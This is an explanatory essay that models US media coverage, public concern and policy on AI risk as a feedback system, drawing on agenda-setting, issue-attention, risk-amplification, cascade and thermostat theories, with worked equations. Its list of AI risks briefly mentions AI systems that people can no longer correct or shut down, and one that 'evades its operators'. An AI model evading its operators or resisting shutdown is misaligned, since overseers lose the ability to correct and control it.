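# Public opinion and media coverage of AI risk as a feedback system

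## What does it mean to model opinion on AI risk as a dynamic system?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about artificial intelligence (AI), but few place it among the country's most important problems. Politicians and AI companies still sometimes react within days when AI's dangers make the news.

A dynamic system is a set of quantities that change over time and affect one another. Modelling opinion on AI risk this way means writing down how much the news media report on the risk, how worried people are, and what politicians and companies do about it, then stating how a change in any of these affects the others. System dynamics, a well-known method for building such models, began in the 1950s as an aid to corporate managers and later spread to public policy. Most of the polling and news data on AI come from the United States, and the links may be stronger or weaker in countries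 with different media, parties and legislatures.

### Which risk?

"AI risk" covers at least four kinds of danger:

- Loss of human control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. Human extinction is the extreme case.
- Misuse, where people use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, fraud or the making of weapons.
- Job loss, when employers replace workers with AI or stop hiring.
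- Everyday harms, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice, a leaked conversation or a biased decision about a loan.

A modeller has to choose which of these fears to track, because they may not rise and fall together. A round of layoffs may frighten people who have never thought about extinction. The remedies also differ, since unemployment insurance does nothing about an AI system that evades its operators. Pollsters ask about some of these fears separately, and Gallup's series on job loss rose seven points in a year, according to Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026). Worry about the environmental effects of AI, which fits none of the four kinds, has also grown, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

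Many popular poll questions don't mention any particular danger. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans say AI is developing "too fast". Some of them may be thinking of their jobs and others of human extinction. If a modeller compares that answer with a count of news stories about extinction, the link may look weak only because the two concern different things.

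*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) presents a model in which developers' reputations in the media are the only check on unsafe products. The paper acknowledges that the model covers harms to individual users, such as bad advice from a health application, but not consequences for society at large, such as copyright violations and biased decisions. Those would call for "a substantially different model".

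### The state and its parts

The central idea, a system's state, comes from control engineering. Frazzoli's *State-space Models* (2011) defines the state at a given time as the information that, together with the inputs from then on, lets one predict uniquely what the system will do. The state therefore sums up everything in the past that still affects the system's future. Chen's *State Space Intro* gives the example of a weight on a spring. To predict where the weight will go, one needs its present position and velocity and the force that will act on it, but not its earlier path.

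A modeller of opinion on AI risk hopes that a few numbers from this month are enough to predict next month's, so that the model can leave out the earlier history. If people who have lived through several false alarms react less to the next one, the model also needs a variable for their accumulated weariness.

Six quantities recur in any account of the subject.

Coverage is how much the news media report on AI risk in a given period, for example the number of stories in a month. Concern is how worried people say they are about AI. A person can be very worried about AI and still vote based on petrol prices, so a model must also include salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others.

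Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, formalizes salience with a model in which voters judge a politician on many issues. Each voter gives each issue a weight that measures its importance, and the weights add up to 1. Whether an issue is also a *problem* depends on the gap between what the voter wants and what the voter is getting. Multiplying the weight by the gap shows how far the issue is an important problem.

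Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5, health care 0.3 and AI 0.2, and the gaps are 5, 4 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives 2.5 for the economy, 1.2 for health care and 1.8 for AI. When asked for the most important problem facing the country, this voter names the economy, even though the gap on AI is much wider. If the economy improves and its gap falls to 3, its product drops to 1.5 and the voter names AI instead, although the gap and weight for AI haven't changed.

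Pollsters often use that "most important problem" question to measure salience, and the example shows why a low score is hard to read. The form of the question matters a great deal. In the autumn of 2026 about 1% of Americans volunteered computers and technology as the top problem in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, while 35% included AI among the issues most important to their vote in a survey that EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) relayed. So "few" in the opening puzzle holds for the first kind of question and is doubtful for the second. Asking people for the most important *issue* instead of the most important problem does not solve the difficulty, and a good measure of importance "remains elusive", in the words of Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*

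Political pressure is the incentive to act that concern and salience together give politicians. Wlezien reasons that people watch what politicians do on issues they care about, so it is in politicians' interest to follow opinion on those issues. A modeller can express this by multiplying concern by salience, so that pressure is small whenever either one is small. However, politicians respond to what they believe voters care about, and that belief can be out of date. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) polls senior congressional staff on what they think voters care about, and in April only 6% of them put AI among voters' top three issues.

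Policy is the strength of the AI rules in force, so a bill that has not passed does not count, however much attention it gets. Company conduct covers how AI companies (the firms that develop the most capable models) test their models, when they release them, what they disclose, how they lobby and what they tell the public about the dangers.

Media coverage is a flow, which starts again each month with new stories. Policy is closer to a stock, which carries over from one month to the next, because a law stays in force until someone repeals it.

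### The arrows

An arrow in a model of public opinion on AI risk means that a change in one quantity causes a change in another.

| From | To | How it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Coverage | An accident, a resignation or a product release gives journalists a story |
| Coverage | Concern | People learn of dangers they have not met themselves |
| Coverage | Salience | Repeated stories move AI up against other issues |
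| Concern and salience | Political pressure | Politicians see votes to win or lose |
| Political pressure | Policy | Legislators and regulators make rules |
| Policy | Company conduct | Companies comply, or move their work elsewhere |
| Political pressure | Company conduct | Companies act early, hoping to head off rules |
| Concern | Company conduct | Customers and employees complain or leave |
| Policy | Coverage | Bills, hearings and lawsuits make news |
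| Company conduct | Coverage | Launches, scandals and companies' own warnings make news |
| Concern | Coverage | Editors run more of what worried readers want to read |
| Policy | Concern | New rules reassure some people |
| Coverage | Policy | Officials answer the news before opinion has moved |

Researchers have a particular reason to expect media coverage to strongly affect public concern about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) points out that ordinary citizens have little personal experience of such new technologies, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) repeats the argument. This argument was more convincing when few people used AI. News stories may have less influence on someone who works with a chatbot every day, because that person has another source of evidence.

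Direct experience may matter even more for salience. In a discussion for the magazine The Argument, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would change that. Salience can also drop for reasons unrelated to AI. As the political science site Good Authority explains, an economic crisis or a pandemic can take an issue off voters' minds even when the issue itself hasn't changed.

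Political scientists disagree about the main direction of influence between politics and the media. *One concept, many interpretations*, a review of research on the media's role in politics, describes one group that tries to find out whether the media or politicians lead. Another group, which includes Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner in *A Failure to Communicate*, assumes that most action starts in politics and that the media then reinforce it. Others think the media play no part. Concern about AI could start in politics if a senator announced a hearing, reporters covered it, and viewers who had not thought about AI that week began to worry.

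The arrows that bypass the public are relevant to the opening puzzle because they show how reactions can be fast even when salience is low. A minister or chief executive can read a damaging story in the morning and issue a statement by evening, with no change in how voters rank AI. Such reactions may not lead to lasting rules, because passing a law is much harder than issuing a statement.

The modeller decides what belongs inside the system. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on system definitions call everything outside the system its environment, and define an input as something the environment imposes on the system. In a model that does not try to explain accidents, an accident at an AI company is an outside event and therefore an input. A model meant to test whether regulation prevents accidents has to include them in the system, with an arrow from company conduct to accidents.

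### Feedback, persistence, lag and loop gain

When arrows lead from a quantity back to itself, they form a loop. In a reinforcing feedback loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. In a savings account, for example, interest raises the balance, and the higher balance earns more interest. Similarly, more coverage of AI risk may make people worry, and worried people click on more stories about AI, which encourages editors to run more of them.

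In balancing feedback, a change sets off effects that reduce it. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating off as the room warms. Similarly, if concern about AI leads to rules that make people feel safer, concern falls again. An arrow reverses the direction of change when more of one thing leads to less of another, as when more rules lead to less concern. A loop with an odd number of these reversing arrows is balancing, and a loop with an even number, including zero, is reinforcing.

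Political scientists usually call feedback "positive" or "negative" without meaning that it is good or bad. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* associates negative feedback with slow policy change and positive feedback with rapid, even explosive, change. Baumgartner and Jones observe in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that research traditions have tended to build on one or the other. AI risk plausibly involves both, so a model needs to allow for both.

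Persistence is the share of a quantity's level that carries over from one month to the next. If, for illustration, coverage had a persistence of 0.5 and concern had a persistence of 0.9, then after three months an eighth of a sudden rise in coverage would remain, compared with nearly three quarters of a rise in concern. People would still be worried long after coverage had fallen.

A lag is the delay between a change in one quantity and its effect on another. Balancing feedback with a long lag can overshoot. In an old shower, for example, the water stays cold, so the bather turns the tap further, and a minute later the water is scalding. Lags in politics vary widely. A story can produce a press release the same day, while a law may take years and arrive after concern has faded or the technology has changed.

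Loop gain is how much of a lasting change returns after one trip around the loop. For example, when a microphone is near its own loudspeaker and the volume is low, each echo is fainter than the one before, and the sound dies away. Above a certain volume, each echo comes back at least as loud as the last, and the loudspeaker howls.

Suppose something permanently adds 10 stories a month to coverage of AI risk, and the loop through concern has a gain of 0.5. The extra worry brings 5 more stories a month, those bring 2.5 more, and so on, so the total rise approaches 20 a month. A loop with a gain of *g* multiplies a lasting change by 1/(1 − *g*), so a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10. If the gain is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and coverage keeps rising until something outside the loop stops it, such as the number of pages in a newspaper. A balancing loop has a negative gain, and a gain of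 −0.5 would reduce the lasting rise from 10 stories a month to about 6.7.

### Why not use a poll, or a simple chain?

A single poll shows the level of opinion but not how it is changing, just as a photograph of Chen's weight on its spring shows its position but not its velocity. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys to guard against the quirks of any one question. This gives a much more reliable estimate of the level of opinion, but still can't show what will happen next. Half the public may be worried in a month when coverage is rising and a bill is close to a vote, or in a month when the last scandal is fading. The polls would match, but the following six months could be very different.

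The common alternative is a one-way chain, in which media coverage alarms the public and the public pushes politicians to legislate. A chain is easy to understand and estimate, but it leaves out effects that run the other way. If a senator's hearing started the coverage, a chain would attribute to the media an effect that began in politics. It also can't represent a law that calms people, or one that alarms them by making news. A chain is in effect a dynamic model with a loop gain of zero, meaning no feedback. If the reverse effects turn out to be very weak, the chain is good enough and there is no need to model them.

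### What such a model is for

One use of a dynamic model is to explain the past. The modeller starts from the levels of coverage, concern and policy at some date, feeds in the events that followed, and checks whether the output resembles what happened. The modeller can then remove a causal link and rerun the model to test whether that link was needed. This test is limited because different sets of links can often reproduce the same short history.

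A model can also help compare possible interventions. One could run it twice with the same events, adding a duty on companies to report accidents in the second run, and compare the resulting coverage, concern and policy. This can reveal effects that a one-way chain of causes would miss. For example, compulsory reporting might make companies more careful but also supply the press with a steady stream of alarming stories. *Leverage Points* summarises the systems theorist Donella Meadows's view that it is more useful to slow a system down than to hope its delays will disappear. For AI, that would favour giving legislators more time over trying to make them legislate faster.

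Forecasting is the most demanding use of a model. By Frazzoli's definition, a prediction requires the present state and the future inputs, and nobody knows the date of the next accident or resignation. The sensible forecast is therefore conditional, for example that if an accident of a certain size happens in March, concern will rise by a certain amount and fall back over a certain number of months. Even a conditional forecast requires numbers for every arrow in the model, but a model can be useful for thinking through the first two tasks long before anyone has those numbers.

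## What do theories of attention and policy say about the feedback?

No theory covers the whole loop from media coverage to public concern to policy and back to coverage. Communication researchers, psychologists and political scientists have each explained part of it, mostly using American cases such as elections, toxic waste and defence spending. Together they provide most of the causal links a model needs, but they disagree about what happens after the public becomes alarmed.

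### From coverage to salience

Agenda-setting is the theory that people judge how important an issue is by how much coverage it gets in the news. Editors decide which stories to run and how prominently, and audiences take long stories and repeated top placement as signs that an issue is important.

McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested this during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they categorized the subjects of political content in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between media emphasis and voters' priorities was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

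The mechanism doesn't require anyone to change their mind about an issue. The political scientist Bernard Cohen, whom McCombs and Shaw quote, thought the press was often unsuccessful in telling people what to think but "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". The arrow therefore runs from coverage to salience. A modeller would need other evidence to add an arrow from coverage to concern.

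McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove the theory. Editors might have been following their readers' interests, or editors and readers might both have been reacting to the same events. They replied to the first objection that five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill, so the editors were unlikely to be following voters there. They replied to the second that voters had almost no other way to follow a campaign. This reply is weaker, since a voter with a son in Vietnam did not need a newspaper to worry about the war. The study also compared only a handful of issues at one moment, so it could not show that coverage changed before voters' concerns did.

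Later experiments addressed whether news coverage comes before public concern or follows it. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982), residents of New Haven watched edited newscasts over several days. Afterwards, viewers who had seen extra stories about a problem rated it as more important. The researchers controlled the coverage, so neither outside events nor the viewers' interests could explain the difference. It is harder to say how long the effect lasts outside a laboratory.

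According to *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004), researchers have since expanded from studying which issues the news makes prominent to also studying which *attributes* of an issue it makes prominent. A modeller may therefore need more than a count of stories. Two months with the same number of stories can have different effects if one month's stories focus on the danger and the other's on the remedy.

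A minor result from Chapel Hill bears on whether concern also affects coverage. Among voters with a strong interest in politics, 36% of the 25 who spoke emotionally about their most important issue had read about it in a newspaper in the past day, compared with 58% of the 12 who spoke matter-of-factly. With groups this small, the gap could easily be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that worried people always want more news about what worries them.

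### Why attention runs out

Agenda-setting theory includes no limit on how important an issue can become. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) adds one by treating public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "arenas" such as the news media and legislatures, each with a finite carrying capacity. Links between the arenas produce reinforcing feedback, as when a hearing makes news and the news prompts another hearing. Attention to a problem stops growing when space runs out, a rival problem takes the space, or the drama fades.

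Geels and Penna (2015) draw a hierarchy of problems from this model. A few problems have "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because activists and professionals keep raising them, and most get little. If a news programme has room for twelve stories and one problem's share goes from two to five, other problems lose three stories. Coverage of any issue therefore depends partly on unrelated events.

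Hilgartner and Bosk proposed ways to test their model but did not test it statistically. Zhu (1992) did so in *Issue Competition and Attention Distribution*, using the US budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, and found that these issues gained public attention at one another's expense. Climate change also fits the model's emphasis on drama, since scientists' warnings attracted little public notice in the United States until the heat and drought of summer 1988.

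Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, had earlier traced the decline to a different cause. In his "issue-attention cycle", an issue passes through five stages:

1. A bad condition exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
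4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others suppress the thought because it threatens them, and others get bored. A newer issue is usually entering its second stage by then.
5. The issue stays in the background and occasionally returns, while the agencies and programmes created at its height continue to work.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority (usually less than 15% of the population), to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to lack lasting excitement. He also thought that conditions are usually worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, so in his view a rise in concern is weak evidence that the danger has grown.

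His evidence was his own reading of American politics, with the environment as the main example. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in data. They recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Energy, for example, had 4% of its changes in the 1960s and 54% in the 1970s.

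Government activity did not return to its old level after a peak. It was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it in the five areas where Peters and Hogwood made the comparison. This supports Downs's fifth stage, and a modeller can represent it by making policy more persistent than coverage. Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks with 79 Gallup polls on the most important problem. Public salience and government activity peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve areas, and government activity peaked a decade later in four. In the remaining area, welfare, government activity peaked first.

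However, government reorganisations are a poor measure of public boredom. Peters and Hogwood showed that official activity comes in waves, which fits Downs's explanation but also several others. A decade is also far too long a unit for measuring a cycle that might last months. Peters and Hogwood added that a crisis such as the Second World War does not fade from attention simply because people tire of it.

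The attention AIDS received is hard to explain if attention is always brief. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) asked how a problem can remain important in the media for years, when most observers describe the media as having a short attention span. Hilgartner and Bosk's model allows for lasting attention because, in it, new definitions of a problem replace old ones. A disease can be a medical mystery one year and a dispute about schools or drug prices the next, and each definition brings new drama.

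### How alarm spreads and grows

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework to explain why some dangers cause far more alarm than experts think they deserve, and others far less. An event sends out signals about a risk. "Amplification stations", such as scientists, the news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends, pick up some signals and drop others, then interpret and pass on the ones they keep. People respond by avoiding a product, protesting or demanding rules. Those responses have further effects, which can set off another round of signals and responses.

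Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. Operators also shut down and restarted their plants more often for safety checks, although starting and stopping are the riskiest phases. The response to a danger can thus change the danger, which is another reason to treat accidents as part of the system.

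The public's reaction to an event depends on more than the size of the harm. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can cause much more if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Kasperson and colleagues call this an event's "signal value". Their examples of high-signal events include resignations "in conscience" by regulators or company officials, because the public may conclude that managers are hiding something. They also describe the opposite of amplification, attenuation, and give the low public interest in indoor radon and in driving without seat belts as examples.

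Kasperson and colleagues offered examples and called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework". In *Incorporating structural models into research on the social amplification of risk*, Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993) then fitted statistical models of how physical harm, perceived risk, media coverage and public response combine to produce an event's effect on society. Media coverage and public response both played crucial roles, and the public response seemed to depend on whether people blamed incompetent managers and saw the event as a sign of future risk. A 2015 experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, described by Jagiello and Hills (2018), provides evidence that personal networks also play a part. People passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew as they retold it.

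The word "amplification" is the framework's weak point because it suggests a true signal that society makes louder. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is any "true" risk separate from how people experience it. But without such a baseline, researchers cannot measure how much amplification took place, and the framework can fit almost any reaction after the fact.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe a feedback loop based on the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an "availability cascade", talk about a danger makes examples easier to recall, so the danger seems more plausible and more people talk about it.

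Two processes drive this reinforcing loop. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the apparent beliefs of others. Suppose only Ann has looked at evidence about a waste dump. If she and Bob seem alarmed, Carla assumes they have a reason, and Dan then has three alarmed neighbours to go by. In a reputational cascade, people hide their doubts so as not to seem callous or foolish. The two cascades reinforce each other because listeners can't tell which alarmed people are sincere.

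A cascade also requires people to differ in how readily they join in. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the example of a crowd of 100 people in which the first acts without any prompting, the second acts once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have acted. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first person acts. The average willingness to act has hardly changed, so a poll would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

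Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Local newspapers reported residents' fears, and one resident, Lois Gibbs, organised a campaign. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner called for 25 pregnant women and small children to move away temporarily. Officials meant this as a precaution, but it increased the alarm. Gibbs asked what the chemicals must be doing to everyone else. By 1980, 80% of Americans favoured prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion for five years of clean-up.

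Kuran and Sunstein regard the danger at Love Canal as unproven and cite several official studies that found no abnormal pattern of illness. *Reproductive Outcomes among Former Love Canal Residents* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) later found more preterm births than expected among children born there before the evacuation. The case shows how alarm can exceed what the evidence supports at the time, but it is a poor example of alarm about a danger that did not exist.

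A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include both McCarthyism and the struggle for black civil rights, and they credit such campaigns with drawing attention to long-neglected problems. How fast a belief spreads is therefore not evidence for or against it.

Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had people take turns guessing which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from, and many followed earlier guesses against their own evidence. The theory is harder to test on real controversies. Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases knowing how they had ended, and the reputational part of the theory depends on private doubts that people are assumed to conceal.

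### When attention turns into policy

Public alarm is not enough to produce a law. To study why governments take up some ideas and not others, John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in US health and transport policy over four years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three "streams" develop largely independently. The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials regard as needing action. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists refine for years, often before anyone else is interested. The politics stream includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

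A policy window opens when a crisis draws attention to a problem or when politics shifts, for example after an election. Advocates whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs then try to attach a proposal they already have to the problem getting attention. Supporters of federal funding for urban public transport presented it first as a way to reduce traffic, then pollution, and then energy use. If nobody has a workable proposal, or if attention to the event fades, the window closes and little changes.

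For a model, this means that the effect of political pressure on policy varies over time, so the same pressure may produce a law in one month and nothing in another. Kingdon also found the media less important than he had expected. Only about a quarter of his interviewees treated the media as important, and he thought coverage mostly magnified movements that had started elsewhere. This is evidence against any model in which coverage drives policy directly, though it comes from specialists, who may underrate influences from outside their own circle.

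Critics doubt that the streams are independent, since politicians sometimes commission a proposal and then look for a problem to justify it. The theory is also hard to refute, because an open window is easiest to recognise after a law has passed. *A River Runs Through It* (Jones et al., 2016) reviewed 311 studies that used Kingdon's framework and found that researchers applied its concepts inconsistently.

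Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that most policies change little for many years and then change a great deal in a short time, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. During the stable years, a small group of specialists, companies and legislators controls an issue, helped by its favourable public image, and balancing feedback absorbs most challenges. When the image becomes unfavourable, opponents take the issue to other committees, courts or levels of government. Each success attracts more attention and opponents, so the feedback becomes reinforcing.

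Nuclear power in the United States was one of their main cases. They counted articles and congressional hearings over several decades and classified the articles by tone. Coverage was favourable in the 1950s but turned critical from the late 1960s, as new committees and agencies took an interest. Regulation tightened, and orders for new plants had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Anyone who began with the accident would credit it with a change that was already well under way.

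In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner tested the idea on US government budgets. Annual changes in spending included many more tiny adjustments, and many more huge ones, than a bell curve with the same spread would. This pattern fits long periods of calm interrupted by sudden change. But slow institutions that let pressure build up would produce a similar pattern, so it does not show that media attention caused the jumps. Forecasters also cannot use it to predict when the next jump will come.

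### The public as a thermostat

The arrow that completes the loop runs from policy back to opinion. Christopher Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), argued that people compare what the government does with what they want it to do, and ask for more or less accordingly:

*R* = *P\** − *P*

Here *P* is the present level of policy, *P\** is the level the public prefers, and *R* is the public's demand for more. When *R* is negative, people want less.

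Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100 the present rules stand at 40 and the public would like 70, so demand for stricter rules is 30. If a new law raises policy to 60, demand falls to 10, although the public's ideal has not changed. If an accident then raises the ideal to 90, demand returns to 30, and a poll would give the same result as before the law. In a model that tracks only *R*, the two situations are identical.

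This balancing loop works only if people notice what the government has done and politicians respond to the resulting change in public opinion.

Wlezien tested the public's half of the loop using spending, because budgets provide a number for *P*. Since 1973 the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Subtracting the share who say "too much" from the share who say "too little" gives an estimate of *R*. No survey measures *P\** directly, since few people could name their ideal defence budget, so Wlezien used stand-ins. One stand-in for defence was how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. He then estimated whether demand for more spending was lower when spending was higher, holding the stand-ins constant.

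The pattern appeared both for defence and across a group of social programmes, and was clearest for defence. In 1980 a majority of Americans said that the country spent too little on defence. The government then increased defence spending sharply, and by the middle of the decade many more people said "too much" than "too little".

In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien extended the test from the United States to Britain and Canada. They found thermostatic responses in all three countries, but weaker ones on less salient issues and where a federal system makes it hard to see which government is responsible. Atkinson and colleagues found in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021) that American attitudes behaved like a thermostat mainly on issues that divide the two parties. On social equality issues, such as the rights of women and gay people, opinion moved steadily in one direction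 for decades, whatever the government did.

Regulation is also harder to model than spending. A budget is a single figure published every year, while the strength of a set of rules depends on their wording, their exceptions and how strictly officials enforce them. A modeller has to construct a measure of *P* before estimating anything, and two reasonable measures could give different results.

### Where the predictions conflict

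The theories differ most clearly in what they predict after a peak of alarm.

| Theory | If no new rule follows | If a rule passes and people notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Attention fades as people see the cost of a solution | Attention still fades, but the new institutions remain |
| Competition for space (Hilgartner and Bosk) | Attention fades when a more dramatic problem appears | The same |
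| Availability cascade (Kuran and Sunstein) | Alarm may last for years or collapse suddenly | Alarm may continue, and official action may increase it |
| Punctuated equilibrium (Baumgartner and Jones) | Attention may spread to other committees or courts | Early success may bring more attention and more rules |
| Thermostat (Wlezien) | Demand for more stays high | Demand for more falls |

Downs wrote about attention, while Wlezien measured demand, which explains part of the conflict between them. A person can stop thinking about toxic waste and still answer "too little" when a pollster asks about spending on it, so the two theories could both be right about different survey questions. A modeller who used a single variable for "public opinion" would have to choose between them unnecessarily.

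The years after Superfund show how easily the measures can mislead. The law passed in 1980, yet Kuran and Sunstein report that in a 1987 Environmental Protection Agency study, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to clean-up. The law may have failed to calm a cascade, but the ranking can't settle whether the thermostat was working. People can rank a danger first without asking for more spending on it, and they may have thought that the clean-up was going badly.

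A better test would be to ask the public every month how worried they are, which problems they consider most important, and whether the government should do more, less or about the same. The results would be most informative when one state adopted a rule and a similar state did not. If demand for more government action fell only in the state with the new rule, and mainly among people who had heard of it, that would support the thermostat model. If attention fell equally in both states, the cause would more likely be Downs's cycle or competition from other news.

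The timing of declines in interest could help distinguish Downs's explanation from Hilgartner and Bosk's. Downs expects interest to fall as people recognise the costs, even when there is little other news. Under Hilgartner and Bosk's model, the sharpest falls should coincide with the arrival of a rival story. If concern stayed high with or without a rival story, that alone would not show a cascade, because the danger might simply have persisted. Stronger evidence would be that people expressed more alarm in front of their neighbours than in an anonymous survey, or that many changed their minds as soon as a few respected people voiced doubts.

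Even this comparison could fail if an accident prompted the law. The accident would raise the amount of policy people want at about the same time as the law raised the amount they have. Demand for more policy would barely change, and it would look as if the public had not noticed the law.

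## How can the feedback be written as equations?

A first model needs only two quantities, coverage and concern, and one equation for each:

next month's coverage = *aM* + *bC* + *e*

next month's concern = *dC* + *gM*

*M* stands for this month's coverage of AI risk and *C* for this month's concern. Both count from their usual level, so zero means an ordinary month, with the usual amount of news and worry. The other letters are:

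- *a*, the persistence of coverage, as reporters follow up their own stories.
- *b*, the extra coverage that one unit of concern brings, as editors respond to worried readers.
- *e*, an event from outside the loop. In most months it is zero.
- *d*, the persistence of concern.
- *g*, the extra concern that one unit of coverage brings.

If *b* and *g* are both positive, coverage and concern form a reinforcing loop. *Dynamics of media hype* (Chung, 2018) describes such a loop in South Korea, where environmentalists opposed a railway tunnel through a mountain. The monthly number of newspaper articles and website posts about the tunnel had a correlation of 0.97 with the monthly number of readers' comments and visits. *b* and *g* can't be estimated separately from this correlation, and part of it is automatic, because readers can only comment on articles that exist. Each wave of attention also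 peaked during one of an activist's hunger strikes, which count as events in the model.

### One event, month by month

Suppose that *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.2, *d* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1, and that a single event raises coverage by 1 in the first month. These are round numbers to show how the equations behave, not estimates.

| Month | Coverage | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
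| 3 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.154 |
| 6 | 0.087 | 0.150 |

In month 3, for example, coverage is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.27, and concern is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14.

Concern peaks in month 5, when coverage has already fallen by about 89%. Each month concern loses a tenth of its level and gains a tenth of coverage's level, so it rises until coverage drops below it.

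This delay can mislead anyone who compares news and polls from the same month. Over the first five months, coverage falls and concern rises every month. A researcher with only those figures might conclude that news about AI risk calms people, even though coverage is the only thing that raises concern in this model.

### When the alarm dies out

To find the long-run behaviour, look for a pattern in which coverage and concern both change by the same factor, λ, every month. Without new events, the equations become λ*M* = *aM* + *bC* and λ*C* = *dC* + *gM*. Eliminating *M* and *C* gives

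(λ − *a*)(λ − *d*) = *bg*

The larger of the two solutions for λ decides what happens in the end, because the other pattern dies away faster. If the larger solution is below 1, the alarm fades. When *a* and *d* are themselves below 1, this is the case exactly when

*bg* < (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

The left side is the strength of the two arrows between coverage and concern, and the right side is how quickly coverage and concern each fade on their own. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.05, so the alarm fades.

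Dividing one side by the other gives the loop gain:

*G* = *bg* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *d*))

A lasting rise of 1 in coverage eventually raises concern by *g*/(1 − *d*), which is 1. That rise in concern eventually adds *b*/(1 − *a*), or 0.4, to coverage, so *G* is 0.4. The multiplier for a lasting input, 1/(1 − *G*), is therefore 1.67. If something added 1 to coverage every month, coverage would settle at 2 without the feedback and at 3.33 with it.

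Feedback also makes concern last longer. Existing concern would halve every 6.6 months if *g* were zero. With the loop in place, the larger solution for λ is about 0.945, so concern eventually halves about every 12 months.

If *b* rises to 0.5, the loop gain is exactly 1 and the shock never fades. Coverage and concern both settle at about 0.17 after a single event. If *b* is 0.6, both grow without limit, but only by 1.6% a month, so they take more than three years to double. For a long time, a system that has just crossed the threshold would look almost the same as one that has not.

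The formula comes from the study of feedback in engineering and climate science. Roe (*Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, 2009) calls *G* the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the multiplier, so readers of that literature need to check which quantity each term refers to. Roe mainly warns that small errors in *G* matter much more when *G* is large. If the true value is between 0.35 and 0.45, the multiplier is between about 1.5 and 1.8. If it is between 0.85 and 0.95, the multiplier is between about 7 and 20.

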